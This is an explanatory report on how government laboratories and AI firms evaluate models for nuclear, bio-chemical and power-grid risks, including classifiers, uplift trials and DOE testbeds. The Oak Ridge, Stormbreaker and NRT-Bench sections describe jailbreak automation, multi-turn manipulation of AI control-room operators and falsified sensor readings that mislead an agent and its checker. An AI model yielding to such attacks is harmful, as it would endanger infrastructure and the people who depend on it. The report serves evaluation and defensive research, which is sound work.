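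Anthropic says that the classifier performed well in use, but it gives no detection or false alarm rate for real traffic. It acknowledges that when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which the company calls hierarchical summarization, analyzes several flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it identified these as harmless.

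These mistakes show a weakness in the calculation above. The rule of three treats each conversation as an independent trial, but during a crisis many people ask about the same subject in the same week, so false alarms can come in bursts. A test set written before the crisis may contain nothing like those questions. Anthropic noted that the synthetic prompts were clear examples, while many real conversations fall into gray areas.

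Anthropic offers one piece of evidence that the classifier catches harmful requests in real use. During routine testing, some of its own red teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. The test was fair in that the red teamers were not trying to trigger or avoid the classifier, but their prompts were openly alarming. Someone who wanted a weapon would have good reason to disguise the request or spread it over many conversations, and Anthropic gives no figures for how well the classifier detects such requests.

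### Can a model without secrets be dangerous?

In the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether the classifier would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks it guards against very little. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and "security theater." She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any and the classifier is unnecessary.

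If she is right, the red teaming is also hard to interpret. If NNSA's experts spent a year questioning Claude and got nothing dangerous, that could mean either that its safeguards held or that it lacked dangerous knowledge. Testing a version without safeguards could show which, but Anthropic has not said whether NNSA had access to such a version.

A model trained on much of the internet might be able to produce secrets without having secret data, since a student did so in 1976. John Aristotle Phillips designed his bomb from public information, and the government classified the result. Zhang and Henderson quote him describing himself as an average or even below-average physics student.

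This reply has become stronger since Khlaaf objected in 2025, because newer models are better at working things out for themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes improved scientific reasoning and says the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic trained that model on web pages, other public and private datasets, and synthetic text. So a commercial model seems able to become dangerous in at least one field without training on a weapons program's files.

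The comparison with chemistry and biology has limits. Phillips produced a design on paper, and the government's decision to classify it does not prove that the weapon would have worked. Anyone with a good design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. A state that can make the material probably has its own physicists, and a small group that needs a chatbot's help with the physics is unlikely to have the material. A model's knowledge may therefore make the difference for only a few actors, such as a government at an early stage of a weapons program. This supports a milder version of Khlaaf's objection, that a model may contain dangerous knowledge but lack of knowledge is seldom what prevents someone from building a weapon.

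Anthropic justifies acting anyway partly with a forecast. In October 2024, in a passage that Zhang and Henderson quote, the company recalled an earlier warning that models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and said it believed models were now "substantially closer" to posing them. On this view, it makes sense to build the filter before it is needed, especially since NNSA's part of the work took more than a year.

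A classifier may also be useful even when the model knows nothing secret, because it can reveal people who are trying to build a weapon, such as someone who repeatedly asks for designs but gets only wrong answers. That benefit depends on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. In its account, Anthropic does not explain what it does with a confirmed case or whether it tells the government.

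The classifier also covers only models whose developers use it. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. But adoption is voluntary, and someone Claude refuses to help can try another chatbot or run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can monitor the conversation.

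Khlaaf's objection is a convincing warning against treating the classifier as proof that Anthropic has stopped anyone from building a bomb. It is a weaker argument against testing, which is how the government would find out whether a model has pieced together something dangerous from open sources. NNSA's findings would be the best evidence for settling the argument, but publishing them could reveal what the model got right.

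### Testing during the 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic was still working with NNSA on evaluations. Six months later, the administration tried to cut ties with the company. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

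On February 27, 2026, the administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." It is unclear from the statement whether the review covered tests of Claude as well as ordinary use.

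The laboratories had a second reason for caution. Hegseth announced that no contractor that does business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and contractors run the weapons laboratories, which also do work for the Defense Department. Buntz (2026) found in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude, so compliance teams were freezing new uses and keeping accounts for different contracts separate.

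Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Officials disagreed too. Days after the ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. That court does not hear appeals from California, so its decision did not directly overturn the August ruling. The Pentagon issued the label, but DOE began its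 review because of the president's order to all agencies.

It is unclear whether any of this interrupted NNSA's testing. The order was broad enough to cover the tests, since an agency has to use a model to test it. But the administration did not apply the order to everything. CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic. By June, US intelligence agencies had also worked with the company on an exercise in which its Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems, an official told the Associated Press. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the model found some of them within hours. Inspecting classified systems with Claude is a much clearer breach of an order to stop using it than testing it for dangerous knowledge. If intelligence agencies could use it for those inspections,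 NNSA could probably have continued its tests, though this doesn't show that it did.

Anthropic's documents don't show whether NNSA still tests its models. On a page about its partnership with DOE, Anthropic lists the classifier among "past projects," but the evaluations could have continued after the classifier was finished. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, has sections on chemical, biological and cyber risks but none on nuclear weapons. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also covers chemical and biological risks but not nuclear ones. These omissions are weak evidence that the testing has stopped, because Anthropic has withheld NNSA's results since the pilot.

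If NNSA's work with Anthropic paused for a long time, the agency could still test other models. It already had OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer in 2025, and it can load an open-weight model without a company's permission. But it would have no current measure of Claude's nuclear knowledge, and the indicators that Anthropic's classifier relies on would still come from tests of much older models.

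## Testing models for biological and chemical weapons risk

Governments closely guard plutonium and enriched uranium, but the starting materials for a biological weapon exist in nature, and much of the equipment is standard in laboratories. The procedures for making such a weapon are still difficult. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the proinsulin trial at Los Alamos, think a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge does. If they are right, testers cannot judge the danger from a model's answers alone and also have to watch people try to use those answers in a laboratory.

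### What written tests miss

Written tests are cheap to run, and a tester can put the same questions to every new model and compare the scores. Their main weakness, which OpenAI (2024) described when it announced a partnership with Los Alamos, is that they don't measure whether someone can do the laboratory work. A person can easily learn that an experiment calls for mass spectrometry, and may even be able to list the steps, but doing it correctly with real samples is much harder. Researchers call this practical ability *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and struggle to put into words.

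Test questions also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the RAND research institute applied item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains came mostly on the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk, so a model's overall score can hide this progress.

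Some researchers give written tests to people instead of models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds on longer computer tasks, usually one each. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who could not (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The newsletter *Novice Uplift?* objected that accuracy rose only from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so people with a model still got most answers wrong. The ratio looks large mainly because accuracy without a model was so low.

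The novices also did worse than the models did alone, so they did not get some of the information the models could provide. A model's own score is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps a novice, even with tasks done on a computer.

### How an uplift study works

Human uplift studies are usually randomized controlled trials, according to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026). Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the model or a control group without it. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

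The control group should have whatever a person would use without the model, which normally means the internet. Researchers have to keep that group from using AI, which is becoming harder as search engines build AI into their results.

Next, the researchers need a harmless task that can stand in for a dangerous one. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing it with a specific kind of attacker in mind, and they list five properties of a good task. First, it must stay safe even when a beginner makes mistakes. It should be hard enough that very few people in the control group succeed, which leaves room for a model to help. It should resemble something the attacker would need to do, and it should divide into parts, so that someone who fails one part can still try the next. Finally, an instrument rather than an observer's opinion should determine success.

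Making a task hard enough conflicts with making it realistic enough. The Los Alamos team expects that finding a task that is both would take an immense amount of trial and error. The team suggests taking a realistic task and making it harder, for instance by limiting the time or leaving out some supplies.

The simplest measure of uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates:

Uplift = *p*(with AI) − *p*(without AI)

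Suppose 20 novices try a task, ten with a model and ten without. Six people with the model succeed, and three without it. The uplift is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. But another 20 people would probably give a different answer. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary from one such study to the next. With *n* people in each group, it is approximately:

√[0.6 × 0.4 / *n* + 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*]

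For *n* = 10, the standard error is 0.21. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from −12 to +72 percentage points. The model may have greatly improved people's performance or slightly worsened it. The table shows what happens if the success rates stay the same but the groups grow.

| People in each group | Measured uplift | 95 percent confidence interval |
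|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | −12 to 72 points |
| 100 | 30 points | 17 to 43 points |
| 1,000 | 30 points | 26 to 34 points |

The formula is rough for groups as small as ten, but it shows why large studies are so expensive. Researchers need four times as many people to halve the width of the interval.

### The Los Alamos study with OpenAI

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced an evaluation that would take place in a laboratory and use GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, along with a voice system the company had not yet released. OpenAI expected it to be the first evaluation of its kind. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that earlier work had found a "mild uplift" from GPT-4 in providing information relevant to biological threats, but only on written tasks.

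OpenAI planned to test both experts and novices. The possible tasks included inserting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge. A novice could show the model unfamiliar equipment on camera and ask for help aloud instead of describing the problem in writing.

The study that Los Alamos published in December 2025 was narrower. It covered ten novices and no experts, and its only task was making *E. coli* produce proinsulin. In early trials, the team tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It described red buttons that weren't on the equipment and distracted volunteers by interrupting with questions. Some volunteers also disliked its voice or had trouble positioning the camera. The team dropped it for the main study, in which participants typed their questions to ChatGPT o1, but still expects voice and vision to be essential in an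 AI lab assistant for people with little skill.

On the first attempt, nine of the ten novices got through day one, when they inserted the DNA. On day two, they had to grow the altered bacteria and get them to start making the protein. Three of the four remaining people in the control group failed at this stage, as did two of the five with the model. Everyone who reached day three completed it.

Three of the four people who finished on the first attempt had used the model. This is weak evidence of uplift, because even if the model had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least three of those four people in the AI group about 26 percent of the time.

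A second attempt narrowed the gap between the groups from two people to one. One person in each group completed all the steps but produced no detectable proinsulin, so the chemical check confirmed success for three of five people with the model and two of five without it.

Five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory published a summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which said that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors." The paper says only that the results are consistent with uplift, which is a better description of such a small study.

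The paper also offers a rule for how many people to recruit. If a determined attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the group with the model should have about 100 people, to detect successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. But 100 people are too few, because if each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that none succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Researchers would need about 300 people for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

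Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run a trial like theirs for every new model, because designing one, getting ethical approval and carrying it out can take months. Their own paper came 17 months after the announcement. The day after the date on the paper, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported on tests of a much newer OpenAI model with the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio. The Los Alamos team proposes, as a compromise, that a group of institutions run a few large trials to pinpoint where models help people, then turn those points into simulated tests that can be run on any model. The simulations might not predict lab results as well once models have changed, so testers would have to repeat the human trials from time to time.

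### A trial with 153 novices

The research organization Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public randomized trial of its kind. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organizers blocked AI models on their devices and on the network. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured capability more than safeguards.

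Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They first practiced with a basic measuring tool, then tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. These three tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In a fifth task, they measured genetic material. They received safety training and a general goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed.

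| | Los Alamos and OpenAI | Active Site |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Two attempts at a three-day task | Eight weeks |
| Help from experts | Yes, when people got stuck | No |
| Main measure | Completing the procedure | Completing all three core tasks |
| Success with AI | 3 of 5 at first, 4 of 5 after two attempts | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Success without AI | 1 of 5 at first, 3 of 5 after two attempts | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |

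The Active Site trial found no sign that AI helped people complete the core tasks. By the formula above, the uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +6. So the models are unlikely to have raised the success rate by more than about six points within the eight weeks. But the relative effect could still be large, because so few people succeeded. According to Hong and colleagues, the success rate with AI could have been between about a quarter of and 2.6 times the rate without it.

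Other measures were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but comparing several tasks in both the full group and this subset makes it more likely that one such result will occur by chance.

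The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people finished, they designed an analysis that pooled the results across tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but together, the results suggest that the models probably helped people modestly, especially in getting started.

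The trial's other findings may also help explain why the models did not help more. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models ordered supplies sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants with AI became less convinced over time that it had helped them, although the control group became more convinced that it would have.

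Sixty percent of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyze, which is the kind of help OpenAI had hoped to test at Los Alamos. In the cell-growing task, the researchers found no link between the number of images a person uploaded and their chance of success. The images may still have helped, since people who were struggling may have uploaded more of them.

### NIST's draft guide to uplift studies

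The two trials reflect different ideas of what an uplift study is for. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and tested it statistically. Romero-Severson and colleagues think people and circumstances vary too much for this approach, and they give observations of how people use a model as much weight as the success rates.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) takes the more formal approach. It adapts a social science framework for judging whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the treatment caused the difference, whether the researchers measured what they intended to, and whether the result applies elsewhere. It also adds a requirement for transparency, so that others can check and repeat the work. The Los Alamos study is weak on the first two criteria because it was so small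 and experts helped participants. Active Site's trial is much stronger on both, but its results may not apply to newer models or to people with more training.

The federal government is now writing its own guidance. On November 24, 2026, NIST announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. CAISSI is taking comments until February 22, 2027, so the recommendations could still change.

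A common guide would be useful even if it didn't settle the argument over statistics. One study may count completed steps and another confirmed products, and at Los Alamos that choice changed both groups' success rates. Researchers also differ in how much help they give participants and whether they turn off a model's safeguards. Government testers could compare trials more easily if researchers at least reported these choices in the same way.

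### Biosecurity groups and biological AI models

Los Alamos set up its AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group by July 2024 to study the benefits and risks of AI and to promote its secure use. The proinsulin study also involved the laboratory's biologists and its National Security AI Office. Los Alamos's internal research program funded the study, and OpenAI provided access to its models. Specialists at Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest have been able to contribute to CAISI's biological and chemical tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

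Besides chatbots, such groups have to consider the biological models that scientists use, which learn from data such as genetic sequences or protein structures and can help design new ones. A trial with novices is a poor way to test these models because most people who can use them well already have scientific training.

*From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) discusses a method that the US National Academies proposed in 2025 for assessing what an AI tool adds to existing biosecurity risks at each stage of research, from design to building, testing and learning from the results. The National Academies also proposed an "if–then" approach, in which experts watch for signs that a particular capability is emerging. This lets a laboratory prepare for a danger without claiming that it already exists, but it works only if the experts choose the right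 signs.

One possible sign is better data. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* reports that these models are currently limited by a shortage of data on what biological molecules do, as opposed to their sequences or fixed structures. Automated laboratories, including "cloud labs" where researchers pay to use machines remotely, could help fill the gap.

### DualChem and chemical risk

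In October 2026, the AI company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of questions for testing AI models for chemical risk. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and CAISSI announced in February 2025. A Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

Earlier chemical benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 questions whose purpose is ambiguous because the same answer could help someone make a useful substance or a harmful one. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train their models on it. This makes high scores easier to trust but the questions harder for outsiders to judge.

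Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models' assessments of how serious a question's potential for misuse was often differed from those of experts. Models usually answered questions even when they identified them as possibly dual-use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

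Answering an ambiguous question isn't necessarily a failure, since most people who ask about chemical synthesis have legitimate reasons. The lack of any pattern in the refusals is more worrying, because a model whose refusals depended on risk would refuse the most dangerous questions more often, even if it answered most questions.

The researchers also wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but DualChem only scores the accuracy of the model's answers. It cannot measure how much better a person would do with those answers than with a textbook, or whether the person could use them in a laboratory. Measuring this for chemistry, as for biology, would take a trial with a control group.

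Biological and chemical weapons also differ in scale. A participant in the online discussion *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* pointed out that a pathogen can multiply and spread from person to person, whereas most chemical threats depend on the amount someone makes and releases. A model's correct answer about a small laboratory reaction is therefore weak evidence about the danger of a large attack. DOE can examine that danger in classified tests under its agreement with the Commerce Department, using information that a public contractor could not include in a benchmark.

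### Do current models add real risk?

In September 2026, Anthropic warned that the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. This warning seems to conflict with the largest laboratory trial, in which Active Site found that leading models gave novices no significant advantage in completing a set of much less dangerous tasks.

The most likely explanation is that models improved a great deal after Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's report. Better models should make fewer errors like the wrong genetic sequences that held back the trial's participants. The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about those of December 2026. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the results a snapshot and recommends repeating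 such studies regularly.

Even so, the trial is a reason not to infer danger from test scores alone. When it began, models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet their users still struggled. Anthropic's claim is also narrower than it may sound, because a model can meaningfully help someone who still fails.

People who consider the risk serious can point out that the eight-week limit was arbitrary. A determined attacker could keep going, and the participants with AI were further along at almost every step. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed. An attacker working alone would have to obtain these without attracting attention, and the trial did not measure whether a model would help with that.

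Automation could weaken the main reason for reassurance, which is that biology requires hands-on skill. General-purpose models have already shown some ability to direct laboratory robots. If robots did more of the lab work, a beginner without that skill could do more with a model's written guidance. Businesses that run experiments for customers can check who the customers are and what they order, but may not do so unless the law requires it.

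The trials also provide little evidence about people who already have some training. A biology graduate starts with many of the skills that Active Site's novices lacked and would be more likely to notice when a model recommends the wrong material. Such a person needs less help to become dangerous, so even a small uplift could matter. OpenAI intended to include experts at Los Alamos to see how much its models could improve the work of trained professionals, but the published results cover only novices.

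## Testing models for attacks on the power grid and other infrastructure

In biology and chemistry, testers mainly want to know whether a model could help a person do harm. With the power grid, they also worry that an attacker could try to manipulate the AI that utilities use. A chatbot could help someone break into a utility's network even if no utility uses it. A model that forecasts electricity demand would be of little use in a break-in, but an attacker who could falsify its forecasts might disrupt the power supply.

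A 2024 DOE assessment of AI in energy infrastructure listed "adversarial attacks against AI" separately from "hostile applications of AI," according to Industrial Cyber's *US DOE rolls out initial assessment report on AI benefits and risks*. The assessment also covered tampering with the software that goes into AI systems and AI failures that involve no attacker.

Testers attack a utility's AI model to see whether someone could manipulate it into malfunctioning. They use a different test to see whether a model could help someone attack a utility, giving it a simulated target and recording how far it gets. A good result on one test is not evidence of a good result on the other, because a model that resists every attempt to fool it may also be very good at breaking into a substation.

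DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) funds work on both problems through its AI-FORTS program. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* page describes two parts of the program. "Secure AI" protects the AI that runs or defends energy systems, and "Secure From AI" covers defenses against AI-enabled attacks and the tests needed to anticipate them. CESER has also developed two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore.

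### Mjölnir

CESER and Lawrence Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. It tests whether an attacker could manipulate the models that utilities use for operations, planning and grid management. Users upload a model and run various attacks against it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The announcement describes attackers as trying to change a model's behavior or extract private information from it, but does not name the attacks that users can run.

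If a utility uploads its forecasting model, one test might make small changes to the weather data and record how much the forecast shifts. Another might query the model repeatedly to see whether its outputs reveal anything about the customers whose records the developer used in training.

The results estimate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, or to expose sensitive data. They also cover how it performs when something around it fails or an attacker gets in. Users can compare models to see which is the most robust "and by what margin," which would help a utility choose between two vendors. The Department of Energy gives no scores for any model and does not explain how the testbed calculates them.

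Electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, AI companies, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations" can use Mjölnir. But a utility that rents a model over the internet usually has no copy to upload, so its vendor would have to take part.

A model that does well in such tests could still cause trouble once a utility connects it to equipment. Idaho National Laboratory can study this on a full-scale test grid that handles up to 138 kilovolts, where its researchers examine how control systems with added AI affect the equipment. In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* announced four AI-FORTS projects. One of them, STAISYS, will take the cheaper approach of putting AI into emulated energy systems and attacking them. The team plans to run enough experiments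 to estimate the damage from each kind of attack and the uncertainty in its results.

### Stormbreaker

In July 2026, CESER and Lawrence Livermore added Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents, to Mjölnir. An agent is a model that can use software tools and take a series of actions toward a goal. Stormbreaker tests agents in power systems and in *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

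*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) explains that office information technology (IT) puts the confidentiality of data first, while operational technology (OT) puts availability, physical safety and reliability first. A successful attack on a substation could cause blackouts or destroy a transformer. OT also uses specialized protocols, and its equipment often gives less helpful error messages than websites do, so a model that is good at hacking websites may struggle with OT.

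An agent is harder to test than a forecasting model because its behavior depends on much more than its underlying model. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the system's instructions, the user's prompts, guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment as other factors. An ordinary benchmark changes only the model and keeps the problems fixed, so it may not predict how an agent will perform at a particular utility.

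Stormbreaker offers two ways around this. In *configuration transfer*, testers change one or more components, such as the tools, and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. In *limit discovery*, they make a scenario harder until the model fails, which can separate models that would all pass a fixed test. For example, they might ask an agent to restore power after one line goes down, then after two, then when a sensor also gives false readings.

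Operators can use Stormbreaker to study AI as a defender or an attacker. Testers could tell the same agent to protect a simulated grid in one run and disrupt it in the next. The testbed can therefore address both dangers, but testing how well an agent attacks doesn't show how easily someone could trick it while it works for a utility.

Attackers may be able to trick agents in ways that a simple test would miss. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines a common precaution, in which a separate program checks an agent's decision before it takes effect. If an attacker has falsified the readings that both of them use, the program may make the same mistake as the agent and approve a harmful action. The paper reviews recent work on agents in power systems, including DOE's testbed, and concludes that none of it tests what happens when these shared readings are falsified. Stormbreaker's users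 can change the environment, so they may be able to add such a test, but DOE's announcement does not mention one.

The same review cites NRT-Bench, a study in which testers' messages led teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room to lose critical safety functions. The testers sent these messages over several turns of conversation, so an agent that refuses a single bad request could still comply with a persistent attacker.

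### How tools change the results

DOE's announcement of Stormbreaker includes no results, but *CritBench*, an independent benchmark from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, shows why configuration transfer is useful. Keppler and colleagues tested five models on 81 tasks involving digital substations, where protection and control devices communicate over a network. The models read configuration files in 30 tasks, analyzed recorded network traffic in another 30, and acted on a simulated device in the remaining 21.

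The researchers ran the tasks with and without a set of tools that turned the substation's protocols into simple commands. Without the tools, the models relied almost entirely on typing general commands into a computer. Across comparable runs, the tools raised the success rate from 58.1 to 77.8 percent. The tools made the most difference when the models had to act on the simulated device:

| Model | Success on live tasks without the tools | With the tools |
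|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Qwen3.5 came last without the tools, behind GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the five models. With the tools, it was almost level with MiniMax M2.5 in second place. Testing only one setup would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the other. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 are open-weight models, so their developers cannot stop an attacker from downloading them and adding tools.

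For most live tasks, the researchers checked the state of the simulated device directly, so a model could not pass just by reporting success. But with only 21 such tasks, each one accounts for almost five percentage points of the score, and small differences between models mean little. The tasks involved an isolated simulated device, so the results don't show that any model could black out a city. Keppler and colleagues found that the models were much better at reading files and exploring a network than at changing how equipment behaved, which an attacker would need to do to cause physical damage.

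### Oak Ridge's Lantern and Photon

Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) looks for weaknesses in AI systems, including those that interpret satellite images, control drones or recognize faces. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also describes a simulated network where the center's researchers test AI-powered cyber defenses against malware. The center's two main tools, Lantern and Photon, were not designed specifically for the grid, but GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* reported that its director, Edmon Begoli, has presented Lantern as a way to understand attacks on critical infrastructure.

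Lantern lets a user attack one model with one input at a time, such as a photo. The user chooses an attack, sees at once whether it fooled the model and how visible the changes are, and then adjusts the attack. In one example in *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025), the user alters only the bumper area of a photo of a minivan to try to make a model identify it as a sports car.

Researchers usually measure a model's vulnerability by its *attack success rate*. They alter every image in a large collection and calculate the percentage that the model then gets wrong. This works well for comparing models, but Young and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't alter images in bulk. Someone trying to evade a face recognition system would keep adjusting one photo until the system failed to match it and the changes were hard to see.

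The same problem could arise at a utility that uses AI to inspect photos of its power lines. Even if few attacks on the model succeeded, an attacker might need to hide only one damaged part. Lantern can show that such an attack is possible, but not how often attacks would succeed, so it complements a testbed such as Mjölnir. Young and colleagues built Lantern for machine learning scientists and AI security researchers, and to show other people how these attacks work. They suggest adding other software for more quantitative results.

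Photon automates attacks on a much larger scale, using Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The team adapted it from DeepHyper, a program that searches for the best settings for training a neural network, to search for the settings that make an attack most effective. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, Photon starts with published attacks, refines the ones that work, and keeps looking for new weaknesses. Many copies run at once and share what they find, and the search ends when the target model's performance stops getting worse.

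On Frontier, Photon can try 60,000 *jailbreak* prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) an hour. Oak Ridge says human red teams could take years to achieve similar results. That is plausible, since a person sending one prompt every five minutes would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to send 60,000. Photon also kept 1,920 of Frontier's graphics processors busy more than 95 percent of the time, which is difficult when so many are working together.

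These figures measure Photon's speed, but not how many prompts succeeded or against which models. Photon mainly tests whether a model's safeguards hold. If a jailbroken model explains how to interfere with a substation, checking whether the explanation is correct still requires an OT specialist or a realistic simulation.

Photon's results are meant to help developers fix their models, but government agencies could also use them to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. CAISER is working with the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to spread its tools across the government. Begoli told GovCIO Media & Research that a human assessment takes many months, but an agency may need to deploy a system within a month.

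### Attacks on simulated plants

Pacific Northwest has published one of the clearest laboratory results on whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure. Its researchers built an agent called ALOHA from Anthropic's Claude and used it against a detailed water treatment plant simulation that the laboratory operates for the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agent had to reconstruct a known type of attack from a plain-English description so that defenders could test whether their protections would stop it.

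Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that reconstructing the attack, which had more than 100 steps, took three hours with ALOHA. Reconstructing such an attack normally takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. When ALOHA hit an error, it wrote its own fix. After the reconstruction, defenders can strengthen the system and run the attack again in an isolated, offline environment.

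This speed would also help someone planning a real attack. But the comparison with weeks of human work is the laboratory's estimate, and the test had no control group working without AI. The researchers were specialists who had built tools for the model, so the result doesn't show how much a novice could do. Following a description of an attack is also easier than devising a new one.

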